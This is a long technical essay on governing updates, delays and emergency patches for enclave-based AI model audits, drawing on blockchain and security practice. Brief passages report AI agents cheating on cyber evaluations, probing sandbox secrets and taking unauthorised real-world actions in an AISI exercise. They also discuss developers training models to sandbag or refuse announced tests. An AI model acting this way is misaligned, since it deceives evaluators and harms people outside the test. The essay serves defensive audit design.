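PALÆMON combines two lists. For example, a company that maintains Python for enclaves, which many applications use, publishes a policy listing the combinations of program hash and library files that it considers safe. Each application has its own policy, which can permit only combinations that an outside service has checked. The application runs only with combinations that both policies permit. If the company discovers a vulnerability and withdraws a combination, that combination is no longer permitted for any application, and the applications' owners need not do anything.

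In an audit, the runner's maintainers could publish the pairs of runner and driver they support, and the developer and auditor could list the pairs they have tested together. Either side can remove a pair alone, but adding one requires both. This favors safety, since a mistaken removal delays an audit, while a mistaken addition can leak a model. However, it also lets the maintainers stop audits. If the developer maintains the runner, it could withdraw a pair to avoid an unwelcome test, so each withdrawal should include a reason that the regulator can check.

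### Replacing a service while it runs

An audit enclave shuts down after each run, so the next run can start the new version. The key service runs continuously, so parties that share one built on CCF have to replace its software without stopping it.

Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* describes how to do this with a service on three machines, which can keep working if one fails:

1. The members approve the new version's hash.
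2. The operators add three machines running the new version, and the members vote to trust them. The service now has six machines and can survive two failures.
3. The operators retire the three old machines one at a time. If the machine that leads the group retires, the others elect a new leader, which stops changes for a few seconds.
4. The members remove the old version from the list.

Between the first and last steps, the service accepts both versions, which makes the change smooth but keeps the flawed version trusted until the members finish. Microsoft writes that members "can" remove the old version once the upgrade has succeeded, and the service works just as well if they forget. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* lists separate proposals for adding and removing a trusted hash, so removal needs its own decision. For an audit, the members could set an end date for the old version in the same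 proposal that approves the new one.

### Which results a fault affects

Some faults come to light only after the regulator has relied on the scores. To find the affected audits, the regulator needs each result to record what produced it:

- the hashes of the runner, the model, the prompts, the grader and the agent software;
- the versions of the firmware and graphics driver;
- the version of the allowlist in force, and the date of the run.

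Suppose the flaw in runner 11 was introduced in runner 9. Someone with the source code can find this out by checking earlier versions for the faulty lines, which is impossible with hashes alone. If the regulator holds 40 results and the records show that 12 came from runners 9 to 11, it has 12 audits to examine. Without the records, it would have to doubt all 40.

What happens next depends on the fault, which is why a withdrawal needs a reason:

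| Fault | Where to look | What to do about old results |
|---|---|---|
| Runner could leak weights | Runner hash | Warn the developers; the scores may stand |
| Runner could leak questions | Runner hash and the questions' hash | Stop using those questions; doubt later scores on them |
| Package could change its own result | Runner hash | Run the test again |
| Grader marked wrongly | Grader hash | Mark saved answers again, or rerun if there are none |
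| Chip's signing key leaked | Firmware version | Treat the attestation as possibly forged |

Leaked questions cast doubt on scores from other runners too. If runner 10 leaked a set of questions in March, a model trained in May may have seen them, so its score on them is doubtful even on a sound runner.

The regulator should keep each attestation together with the certificates that support it, because chip makers may no longer supply those certificates when someone wants to check a result years later. CCF's record format, described in Microsoft's *Built-in Maps*, has a place for both. The list also has to keep withdrawn entries readable so that people can look up the version an old result cites. A correction should appear as a new notice linked to the old result. Otherwise, users who look up the model in the public log would still find a score that the regulator no longer trusts.

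## Waiting periods before an approved update takes effect

The parties can set an allowlist entry to become valid some days after they sign it. If they sign runner 13 on a Monday and it becomes valid on Thursday, both key services reject it until then, and audits continue with runner 12. Blockchain developers call such delays timelocks. The wait starts after joint review has finished, so it adds to the time an update takes.

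### What people can do while an update waits

A waiting period gives reviewers who approved a change in a hurry time to reread it, and people who weren't involved in the approval time to read it for the first time. The owner of a stolen signing key also gets a chance to notice a signature they never made. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes attacks on two blockchain projects that lacked an effective delay. At Beanstalk, an attacker could obtain voting tokens, vote and give them up again within a single block of transactions. At UPCX, an attacker carried out a malicious upgrade before anyone had time to object.

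Outsiders can use the waiting period to rebuild the runner from its source and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person is enough, because a single published mismatch exposes a substituted image. If the build is reproducible, a day is probably long enough. Secret graders are harder to check because only the regulator can rebuild them.

The developer can also decide not to let the new runner have its weights. This is the most valuable use of the delay, because the developer cannot recall weights that have leaked. How much time it really has depends on how quickly it can act. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* uses a helpful definition here. L2BEAT rates the risks of Ethereum's "layer 2" networks, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and record the results on it. Users deposit money in these networks, so they need time to take it out before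 an upgrade they don't trust:

exit window = upgrade delay − time needed to leave

On some of these networks a withdrawal takes about a week, so a seven-day delay leaves users no spare time to withdraw before an update takes effect. L2BEAT also gives no credit for a delay unless users can leave without the operator's help.

In an audit, most of the time a party needs to leave is spent noticing a problem. If a 72-hour wait starts at 6 pm on a Friday and the developer's security staff return at 9 am on Monday, they have nine hours before the update takes effect. Once they notice a problem, a developer with its own key service can remove the hash from its policy in minutes. A developer whose key is in a shared service needs a way to withdraw the key that doesn't depend on the other parties' votes.

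### The delays that blockchain projects use

Phala, the company behind dstack, recommends a wait of 24 to 72 hours for enclaves in production and 1 to 4 hours for others. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* sets out the steps for approving a new image hash:

1. Someone drafts the change to the list.
2. At least two thirds of the signers approve it, for example four out of six. In production there should be five to seven signers from at least two organisations.
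3. The change goes into a public queue and waits.
4. After the delay, anyone can put it into effect. If nobody does so within 7 to 14 days, the approval lapses.

Both the group of signers and the delay are optional. Without them, an administrator's change to the list takes effect at once, which Phala considers suitable only for development and testing.

Phala applies the same delay to removing a hash as to adding one. Suppose the delay is 48 hours and someone finds a fault in runner 13 halfway through it. If the signers queue a removal immediately, it takes effect 24 hours after runner 13 does, so the key service accepts the faulty runner for a full day. The parties therefore need a way to cancel an update that is still waiting, which is a much smaller power than removing one already in use.

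L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets longer waits. A network reaches Stage 1 only if users have at least seven days to leave before an ordinary upgrade, and Stage 2 only if they have 30 days, with exceptions for emergency councils and for some detected bugs.

Most networks offer no such window. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) found from a July 2025 snapshot of L2BEAT's data that the operators of 111 out of 129 projects (86%) could upgrade them instantly. IPTF, an Ethereum task force on privacy for institutions, cites this figure and argues that an escape route offers little protection if the operator can remove it with an upgrade.

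Harm from these instant upgrades is hard to find in the record. Ishmaev and colleagues also collected 32 incidents from 2022 to 2025, 19 of which were disruptions to the component that orders transactions. They call the missing delay a latent hazard that would become apparent only with a malicious or careless upgrade. That seems right, but it means the blockchain record gives little idea of how much harm delays prevent.

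### What waiting costs an audit

Audits keep using the old tests until the waiting period ends. If the update fixes the grader that wrongly rejects "12.0", each model tested in the meantime gets a score that is too low.

Ten updates can wait at once because waiting takes up nobody's time, but corrections that depend on one another have to wait in turn. Suppose the auditor starts using a new runner and finds that it mishandles image files, and the repair then exposes another fault. If each version has to wait three days, the runner and its two repairs wait nine days in total. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so a single 72-hour wait could have used up most or all of its audit.

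The parties can avoid most of this delay by updating the runner between audits. They can also test the pending version on a public model with made-up questions, which would reveal the fault with image files before the waiting period ends.

A delay also gives the developer advance notice. If an entry's stated purpose is "adds a disassembler for harder hacking tasks", the developer learns what the next test covers and has a few days to prepare the model for it. The developer could train the model to do badly on such tasks, or to refuse them, without making it less dangerous in the hands of someone who asks in a different way.

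*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such preparation can go when the provider has seen the audit data. The researchers forged training data so that a model honestly trained on it passed the audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on fresh samples of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not detect the forgery. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to this attack. A developer that knows only the topic of a test can do much less. A few days is also a short time for retraining a large model, though it is enough for some adjustments.

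### Publishing only a hash of the hidden test

The auditor can limit the advance notice by publishing only a hash of the new questions. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Luck and colleagues define a commitment as hiding, so that nobody can learn the content from it, and binding, so that the person who made it cannot later produce different content that matches. Adding a long random string before hashing keeps even a short answer key hidden.

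For an enclave audit, the steps could be:

1. The developer publishes the hash of the model that it wants tested.
2. The auditor publishes the hash of the questions, the answer key and the random string, along with the purpose of the update. The waiting period starts.
3. The regulator reads the questions, recomputes the hash and can object.
4. After the wait, the runner checks that the model and the questions match the two published hashes. It then runs the test and includes both hashes in the attestation.
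5. When the questions are stale, the auditor publishes them with the random string, and anybody can check that they are the ones it used.

The developer has to commit to its model before it sees the audit data. In the insecure scheme that Luck and colleagues attack, the provider sees the data before committing. Under the order above, the developer can still adjust its model during the wait, but the runner will reject the adjusted model because its hash is different. The auditor also cannot swap in harder questions after learning which model it will test.

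This protects only the model that the developer has already committed to. The developer may spend months training the next model with the topic in mind. If the developer has learned much about the questions from earlier audits, Luck and colleagues think a secure audit is unlikely, so the auditor needs fresh questions.

Other proposals use parts of the same idea. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) combines hidden tasks, frozen submissions and standard testing software with a full release afterwards, and argues that each part is weak without the others. For example, if the software isn't fixed, a company can still choose the most favourable way of running the hidden tasks. On 5 February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten research questions in mathematics with encrypted proofs, which were to become readable on 13 February, according to Scientific American. Unlike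 in an audit, the questions were open and the answers sealed, but the answers were still fixed before anyone had tried the test.

As an alternative to revealing everything at the end, *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) suggests that test writers commit to their questions and answers in advance and later reveal a random subset for others to check. Suppose an auditor hashes 1,000 questions separately, each with its own random string, and 20 of them are faulty. If the auditor has to reveal 100 chosen at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one faulty question is among them, and the other 900 stay secret.

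### How long to wait

A longer wait gives people more time to find a fault but keeps the old version in use for longer. A simple model can balance the two. Let:

- c be the cost of one day on the old version;
- q be the chance that the update is harmful;
- H be the harm if a harmful update takes effect unnoticed;
- m be the daily rate at which people find a fault, if there is one.

If the rate is constant, the chance that a fault is still hidden after D days is e^(−mD). With m = 0.5, 61% of faults would survive one day and 22% would survive three. The expected cost of waiting D days is therefore

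cost = cD + qH e^(−mD)

An extra day of waiting adds c to the first term and, at first, takes a larger amount off the second. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

c = mqH e^(−mD)

Solving for D gives

D = ln(qHm / c) / m

If we measure losses in days spent on the old version, then c = 1. For a 1% chance of harm as bad as 1,000 days on the old version, and m = 0.5, D = ln(0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5) / 0.5 = ln(5) / 0.5, or about 3.2 days.

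| Wait (days) | Cost of the old version | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

If the old test is badly broken and the daily loss from keeping it, c, is 5 instead of 1, the formula gives ln(1) / 0.5 = 0, so the update should take effect at once. The same is true for any higher c, because the result is negative. A delay is worthwhile only if qHm is greater than c.

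The right delay depends on what the update could damage. Each tenfold increase in H adds ln(10) / 0.5 = 4.6 days. A new runner that might leak the weights, with H = 10,000, should wait 7.8 days. A corrected grader that can see only the model's answers, with H = 100, should take effect immediately. A single delay for all updates would be too long for the graders or too short for the runners.

The best wait is longest at intermediate values of m. With the other figures as in the first example, it is 1.5 days at m = 2, rises to 3.7 days at about m = 0.27, and falls to zero at m = 0.1. A high m shortens the wait because people find faults quickly, while at a very low m they find too few to justify waiting.

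This also helps to explain L2BEAT's windows. With m = 0.5, a 30-day wait would be best only if the expected harm, qH, were about 6.5 million times the daily cost, but with m = 0.1, 200 times is enough. Such a long window makes sense if the people at risk are ordinary users who may take weeks to hear about an upgrade. A developer's security team should not take that long.

### Where the numbers might come from

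Nobody has measured q or m for enclave audits. The closest figures come from other kinds of software.

Recent attacks on public software libraries suggest a fairly high m. In September 2025, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, an attacker published poisoned versions of about a dozen popular packages, and the community caught them in roughly two hours. GitHub's update tool now waits three days by default before it proposes a new release, except for security updates. In eight of the ten such attacks that William Woodruff examined in *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), the attacker had less than a week before somebody stopped it. If people find 80% of faults within seven days, m is ln(5) / 7, or about 0.23, and the formula gives a wait of 3.6 days. The sample includes only attacks that people found, so the true m may be lower.

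Ordinary defects come to light more slowly. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, studied 112 security patches and found that their makers had revised or withdrawn 20 of them. The median time before anyone announced the problem was 17.5 days. Beattie and colleagues recommended waiting either 10 or 30 days, because the risk of a bad patch fell more slowly after each of those points. That median implies an m of about 0.04, which would mean no wait in the first example. With 18% of patches faulty instead of 1%, and the same H, the wait would be about 50 days. But H = 1,000 is far too high for most of these faults, which mainly broke things that administrators could repair.

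For deliberate attacks, a q of 1% may not be far off. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 10,000 proposals that blockchain communities had approved and executed. They judged 69 (just under 0.7%) to be clearly malicious and another 475 to be irresponsible in ways that kept voters from making an informed choice. An audit with two or three known parties probably attracts fewer attacks, although each party would have more to gain from one.

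### A delay in which nobody looks

The formula treats m as given, but m depends entirely on whether anyone checks the update during the waiting period. If nobody does, m is zero and the expected cost is cD + qH, which only increases as the delay gets longer. A regulator might still be reassured by a 72-hour delay in the policy.

The proposals that Cai and colleagues studied show how this happens. Each has a description in ordinary language and a separate piece of code, and only the code takes effect. Few voters decode the code, so an attacker can describe a routine change and attach code that moves the community's money. Many communities have a delay after the vote, which Cai and colleagues describe as the last chance to inspect the code. The 69 malicious proposals all took effect, so any delays that applied to them did not stop them.

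When a cautious company waits three days to install a new release of public software, thousands of others install it and run into its faults. Beattie and colleagues note in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everybody followed it. In an enclave audit everybody has to wait, because the key services refuse the new runner until the waiting period ends. A rate of 0.23 is therefore probably too optimistic unless somebody has the job of looking for faults. The regulator could appoint that person for each update and ask for a record of what they rebuilt, ran and read. Trial runs on a public model would partly make up for the lack of early users.

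Cai and colleagues built a tool that simulates a proposal before it takes effect and asks a language model to find the words in the description that justify each action. In their tests, it caught 98.3% of the mismatches between descriptions and actions, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. It also withstood about 80% of attempts by an attacker who knew a realistic amount about how it worked. The same method could compare a new runner's code with the purpose that the parties signed. But a tool that takes minutes could run before they sign, so the delay would help only by giving slower human readers time to find problems.

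Some faults will go undetected however long the parties wait. GitHub notes that its three-day delay does little against a backdoor that stays dormant or a compromised build system. If half of all harmful updates contain such faults, waiting can help only against the other half, so q in the formula falls from 1% to 0.5% and the best wait drops from 3.2 days to 1.8. The half that waiting cannot catch still leaves 5 units of expected harm.

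### Compound's seven days

A waiting period can fail to catch a faulty update and then delay the repair, and both happened at Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its COMP token vote on changes to its code. According to OpenZeppelin's *Compound TUSD Integration Issue Retrospective*, a proposal waits two days before voting opens, voting lasts three days, and an approved change then spends two days in a timelock so that users can withdraw their money. Voters added the first two-day wait in April 2021 to give people more time to audit proposals for errors, according to Tally's *Governance Analysis Period* (2021).

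Proposal 62, which changed how Compound rewarded lenders and borrowers, went through all these stages. As Compound (2021) reported, it passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September 2021. It contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than Compound owed them, and they took about $80 million worth. The proposal had been public for seven days, including the two that voters had set aside for audits, and nobody had stopped it.

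The repair had to go through the same process. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that this process existed to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, but it also meant that any fix would take at least seven days. Within hours of the discovery, a member proposed temporarily switching off the rewards. Voters backed the proposal, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software. A better fix took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug.

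More money was at risk in the meantime. Compound kept its undistributed tokens in a separate reservoir, and anyone could trigger a transfer from there to the faulty contract, though nobody had done so for about two months. CoinDesk's *$22M Drained From Compound Contract That Was Hit for $80M Last Week* (2021) reports that one developer later wrote that people had known of the danger for days and that the plan was to keep quiet and hope. On 3 October, three and a half days after the bug appeared, somebody triggered the transfer. It moved 202,472 tokens, which Rekt's *Compound* valued at $68.8 million, into the exposed contract, and users claimed about $22 million of it that day. By mid-October, users had returned 163,000 tokens and left 130,000 unclaimed, and about 200,000 were still missing.

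In the formula, Proposal 62 had a long D and an m close to zero. The repair had a very large c, so its best waiting period was zero. Compound's rules required a seven-day wait for both.

A public waiting period can also point attackers to the flaw that an update fixes. When OpenZeppelin, a security firm that worked for Compound, dealt with another serious flaw in early 2022, it worried that seven days was enough for a skilled attacker to find the flaw by studying the proposed fix. OpenZeppelin avoided the vote by asking the maker of the affected token to fix the problem on its side, which the maker did the day after OpenZeppelin first contacted it. An audit has the same problem if runner 12 fixes a leak in runner 11. Anyone who compares the two during the wait can find the leak while the key services still accept runner 11.

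## Emergency patches

If runner 11 can leak a model's weights, the parties can withdraw it in minutes and take as long as they need to prepare runner 12. The audit stops in the meantime, but no new run can leak anything. An emergency procedure therefore needs separate rules for stopping and restarting, though some existing systems use the same rule for both.

### Three kinds of emergency

How fast the parties must act, and whether they can repair the fault themselves, depends on where it is:

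| | Enclave hardware or firmware | Runner or sandbox | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually learns first | Researchers, then the chip maker | The runner's maintainers, a reviewer or an attacker | The auditor, or whoever finds the questions online |
| What is at risk | Weights, questions and the truth of the attestation | Weights and questions | The score |
| Who can repair it | Chip maker, server maker and cloud company | The parties | The auditor |
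| When to stop | The day the flaw becomes public | Within the hour | Before anyone relies on another result |

Researchers usually warn the chip maker privately, but the parties to an audit learn of a hardware flaw at the same time as everyone else, including attackers. In most recent cases the potential attacker is whoever runs the server, so the risk depends on who that is. If the developer's own cloud hosts the audit, as Google's did in the 2026 pilot, the flaw gives the developer no new reason to fear for its weights. But it could expose the auditor's questions, and a forged attestation could support any score. The developer would then be running the machine with the least to lose, so each party needs to be able to stop an audit without the other's consent.

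The model under test may be the first to notice a fault in the runner. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had, despite countermeasures, worked out the institute's name and an operator's identity, which the sandbox was supposed to hide. The agent didn't escape the sandbox.

The fault can also be in software beneath the sandbox that neither party wrote. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. On servers with AMD processors, a virtual machine that runs another inside it could reach the host's memory. Repaired versions of Linux existed by 21 November, but the stable releases of Debian, a widely used distribution, still lacked the fix. In the meantime, changing one setting blocked the attack, and this would be the quickest remedy for a sandbox built on this software.

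Broken tests are so common that most don't justify an emergency patch. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The auditor can withdraw such a test without anyone having to approve new code in a hurry. A leaked test is harder to learn about, since a developer whose engineers came across the questions would have little reason to mention it.

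A broken test becomes a security problem if the agent taking it can reach the internet, which happened to AISI a week later.

### One hour to stop, nine weeks to restart

In the summer of 2026, AI models reached real systems outside the test environment during several organisations' security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline of how a testing body responded. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times, giving agents internet access, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

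This began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when the institute's security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff started reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. They then reviewed all 122 runs, told GitHub, where the agent had posted its code, and began checking older evaluations for similar behaviour.

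One cause was that AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI adds that this doesn't fully explain what happened, because an agent behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. The agents got out through the internet connection AISI had given them, without breaching the sandbox.

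Restarting took much longer. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had made three changes, which it describes in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

- tighter controls on which internet addresses and services an agent can reach;
- monitoring that watches a test as it runs;
- a fresh look at the design of the tests and of the environments they run in.

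By 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, it could resume most of its testing. It called the changes one phase of continuing work.

An enclave would have made the response harder. AISI's staff could immediately read what the agent had done, whereas the people running an enclave see at most its traffic. Real-time monitoring would have to be part of the runner, which could halt a test and send out one message reporting the halt. The runner could also save an encrypted record of the run that only the regulator can open, so the regulator could find out why the test stopped.

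### How long hardware repairs take

Several flaws in enclave hardware became public in 2025 and 2026:

| Flaw | Public | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (Intel and AMD) | September 2025 | No easy one, because the fault is in the hardware |
| TEE.fail (Intel and AMD) | October 2025 | None planned |
| Two flaws in AMD's code for the TPM, a neighbouring security chip | August 2026 | Available since May 2026 |
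| Skyfall (AMD) | November 2026 | Processor update dated 12 August; update for server makers planned for November |
| Mior (AMD) | November 2026 | Firmware dated 12 August; update for server makers planned for December |

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD's first fixes for the two November flaws were dated three months before the flaws became public. But customers get the full repair through an update from their server's maker, and AMD planned to send server makers their part of the Mior fix only in December, 18 to 48 days after the article appeared on 13 November. Server makers and cloud companies then need more time.

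TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) describes an easier case, in which the fix came out about three months before the news. The parties still have to check that the cloud company installed it, which they can do by raising the minimum firmware version in their key services. Graphics chips have their own firmware and attestation chain, as Gloria Z explains, so an audit on GPUs needs a second minimum version for them.

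Raising the minimum cannot help against a flaw that cannot be fixed. KU Leuven (2025), the university whose researchers found the Battering RAM attack, said that the weakness lay in the hardware design and that data-centre maintenance staff could exploit it without leaving a trace. TEE.fail extended such attacks to newer servers. Its researchers forged an attestation that passed Intel's check at the highest trust level, "UpToDate", according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel could not fix the fault in microcode, the low-level instructions a processor loads when it starts, and AMD planned no firmware update. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type.

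The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another attack, from September 2026, that relied on a device attached to the server's memory. No patch is coming that would end the emergency for faults like these, so the parties have to decide whom they trust near the machine. For example, they could move the audit to a data centre where a neutral company controls who enters. Attestation does not help them make that decision.

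Some faults are in protocols that no single company can fix. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, on a common way of connecting securely to an enclave. An attacker could silently redirect the connection, so that a client that had checked a genuine enclave sent its data to a different machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. An attacker could therefore steal model weights that a developer sent over such a connection. A fix has to wait for a standards group to act and for the products that use the standard to be updated.

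The parties also need to decide which security advisories justify stopping an audit. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD issued more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026. Some of these vulnerabilities were critical flaws in the software for Intel's enclaves, and some fixes were pending or unavailable. An audit that stopped for every advisory might never finish. A sensible test is whether the flaw affects the type of chip in use and could let someone with access to the machine read the enclave's data or forge its reports.

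### The procedure, step by step

For a flaw in the runner, which the parties can repair themselves, the procedure could look like this:

1. *Stop.* Whoever finds the fault sets its own key service to refuse runner 11, without asking anyone. This prevents new runs, but an enclave that already has the key keeps it, so the operator also has to shut down every machine running runner 11. Permissions that lapse unless the parties renew them, like the leases in the harassment-report service, would limit the damage if the operator were slow or unwilling.
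2. *Tell everyone.* Within the hour, the other two parties learn which hashes are affected, which secrets are at risk and how long the fault may have existed. Only the people who will write or review the repair need to know how the fault works.
3. *Write the smallest patch.* The maintainers start from the version in use, change only the faulty lines and raise the security version. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can read a 50-line patch in 15 minutes. If the maintainers add a month of pending improvements, the review takes days and a second fault has somewhere to hide.
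4. *Approve it with every signature.* The developer, auditor and regulator each read the patch, rebuild the runner and compare the hash. If one of them is unreachable, the audit stays stopped.
5. *Let the approval expire soon.* The entry on the allowlist might last ten working days, and nobody can renew it as an emergency.
6. *Review it fully.* People who did not sign in step 4 read the patch and the code around it before the ten days are up.
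7. *Mark or rerun the affected results.* The regulator labels them as under review on the first day, and later clears, corrects or withdraws each one according to what the fault could have done.

Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* suggests that many evaluators would struggle with the first step. A team cannot cancel credentials in an hour if it has never listed who holds them. The report, RUSI (2026), by a British security think tank, drew on three workshops with 39 experts. It found no standard procedures for withdrawing access from outside evaluators, who may keep it indefinitely after they stop needing it.

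The fifth step can fail if reviewers are busy. In the earlier example with three changes a week to review, approval took 15 working days on average, so an emergency patch that joined the back of the queue would usually lapse before anyone read it. Reviewers have to take the patch first, which delays ordinary changes.

In the sixth step, reviewers have to check more than the changed lines, because there are often other faults nearby. Before Mior, some of the same researchers had found two other ways to corrupt the same table during the same start-up process on AMD's chips. The Hacker News reports that Mior is a separate flaw, and that it worked on firmware from both before and after one of the earlier flaws was fixed. A reviewer who checked only whether each patch fixed the reported fault would have correctly confirmed each fix but missed the next flaw.

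A published fix points attackers to the flaw, but stopping first also solves most of this problem. Once every key service refuses runner 11, a thief who works out the flaw can't use it in that audit. The parties need to keep the patch secret only if other audits use the same runner and haven't stopped. Taiko, a blockchain network, encrypts emergency changes until they take effect, according to L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026). Only members of its security council can decrypt them beforehand, and L2BEAT says the council's limited tools make the changes hard to check.

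The other two kinds of emergency need fewer steps. For a hardware flaw, the parties stop, wait for the chip maker's fix, raise the minimum firmware version and check old results. For a broken test, the auditor withdraws the package and marks the results, and the repaired version goes through the ordinary change plan.

### Why stopping should be easier than starting

A needless stop delays testing by a few days, but a bad restart can irreversibly expose the weights. If a needless stop lasts three days and a leak is as bad as 10,000 days of delay, the illustrative figure used earlier for a new runner, then stopping is better whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine is above 3/10,000, or 0.03%. On these numbers, a party should stop even if it thinks the alarm is almost certainly false.

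Another day of checking before the restart is worth the delay if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a leak in the patch. The parties are therefore right to be quick to stop and slow to restart, although this can look inconsistent to outsiders.

This is also why the patch has to be small. If a stopped audit loses five times as much per day as one that continues with an old version, the delay formula still gives a wait of 4.6 days for a new runner with a 1% chance of being harmful. The best wait falls to zero only when that chance is about 0.1%. Reviewers can plausibly reach that confidence with 50 lines of code, but are unlikely to with 2,000.

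The number of signatures should follow the same logic. If any one of three parties can stop the audit, and each has the earlier illustrative 10% chance of failing to act in time, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. At the earlier 2% chance of theft per key per year, a thief has a 5.9% chance per year of getting at least one key and being able to stop audits, which would be a nuisance. Requiring all three signatures for a restart causes more delays, but a thief would then need all three keys to restart an audit.

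A developer that wants an audit to run out of time could abuse an easy stop. In an audit as short as the UK institute's three days with Claude Opus 4.6, reporting a suspected flaw on the first morning could be enough. One remedy is to add every stopped day to the audit's window and hold back the model's release until the window closes, so that the developer gains nothing by stalling. This works only where a law or contract ties the release to the audit. A developer with its own key service could still refuse to release the weights for the audit, but the refusal would at least be on record.

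### Systems that disagree

Other systems that protect secrets or money behind approved code have had to make the same choice, and they have made it very differently.

Customers who add the delay that Phala recommends for dstack lose the ability to withdraw approval of an image immediately, even in an emergency. If the signers find that an approved image is vulnerable, they can sign the withdrawal faster but cannot shorten the delay. Phala says this is intentional, so that everyone can see and review every change, and tells users to plan their incident response accordingly.

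There is a reasonable case for delaying withdrawals in a service that people depend on all day. Withdrawing its image locks the service out of its own keys, so anyone who could withdraw the image instantly could shut the service down at will. An audit enclave runs for only hours, and if it is locked out, the audit has to be rerun. An audit that used dstack would need either a delay on additions only or a key for the weights that stays with the developer.

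Microsoft's CCF lets its members decide whether the operators who run the machines can patch the code alone. Microsoft describes two likely arrangements. In one, the operators are not members. They can't change the code, so nobody has to trust them, but they can't apply a security patch either, and even replacing a broken machine needs the members' votes. In the other, the operators are members who can patch the code alone, which Microsoft acknowledges weakens the constitution's other limits on them.

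The second arrangement gives one party too much power for an audit. It lets that party start new code on the weights so that repairs are quick, but only stopping code needs to be quick.

L2BEAT reports that upgrades to Arbitrum, one of Ethereum's layer 2 networks, ordinarily take about 17 days, but that nine of the twelve members of its elected security council can upgrade everything without delay. In practice the council takes at least 24 hours and usually more, because members check each change with their own tools, and some may not want to sign under pressure. That care makes the council trustworthy but poorly suited to stopping the system in an emergency, and L2BEAT recommends giving someone else a pause button.

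Optimism, another of these networks, already does this. Its foundation can pause the network immediately, without the ten of thirteen signatures that the council would need. The pause expires after six months, and the foundation cannot pause again unless the council agrees. The council can also lift the pause early and revoke the foundation's power to pause.

ZKsync makes the clearest division between stopping and changing. OpenZeppelin (2024), which reviewed its upgrade rules in June 2024, describes these powers:

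| Power | Who must sign | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Short freeze | Between 1 and 9 of the 12 council members, as the council chooses | Up to 12 hours |
| Long freeze | 9 of the 12 council members | Up to 7 days |
| Lifting a freeze early | 9 of the 12 council members | n/a |
| Emergency upgrade | 9 of the 12 council members, 5 of 8 guardians and the ZK Foundation | Permanent |
| Ordinary upgrade | A vote, then the council or the guardians | Permanent, after at least 4 days |

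One signature can be enough to freeze ZKsync's network for half a day, while new code needs approval from three separate bodies. ZKsync's designers meant the council to freeze the network only once per upgrade, but the reviewers found that the code didn't enforce this limit. A hijacked council could have kept the network frozen by repeating the command. ZKsync's developers fixed the flaw before publication.

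An audit could copy most of this, with one change. When a freeze on ZKsync expires, anyone can restart the network, because people's money is stuck in it. In an audit, a flawed runner must not return to use just because a deadline has passed. If one party alone stops the runner, the stop should go to the regulator after a few days. The regulator then either upholds it or allows the runner again and adds the lost days to the audit.

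### When a repair loses its certificate

A rule can also be so strict about approved versions that it discourages repairs. The US standards agency NIST and Canada's cyber security centre run a programme that validates cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data for US federal agencies. Each certificate covers named versions of a module. When a maker repairs a security flaw, the certificate doesn't cover the new version until a laboratory has tested the change and the programme has accepted it. Until then, an agency that must use validated modules may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired one with no certificate.

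The programme eases this with a shorter process for fixes to published vulnerabilities, in which the laboratory retests only what the fix affects. Full validation has often taken more than a year, and in 2024 NIST began giving some modules awaiting validation interim certificates that expire sooner than usual.

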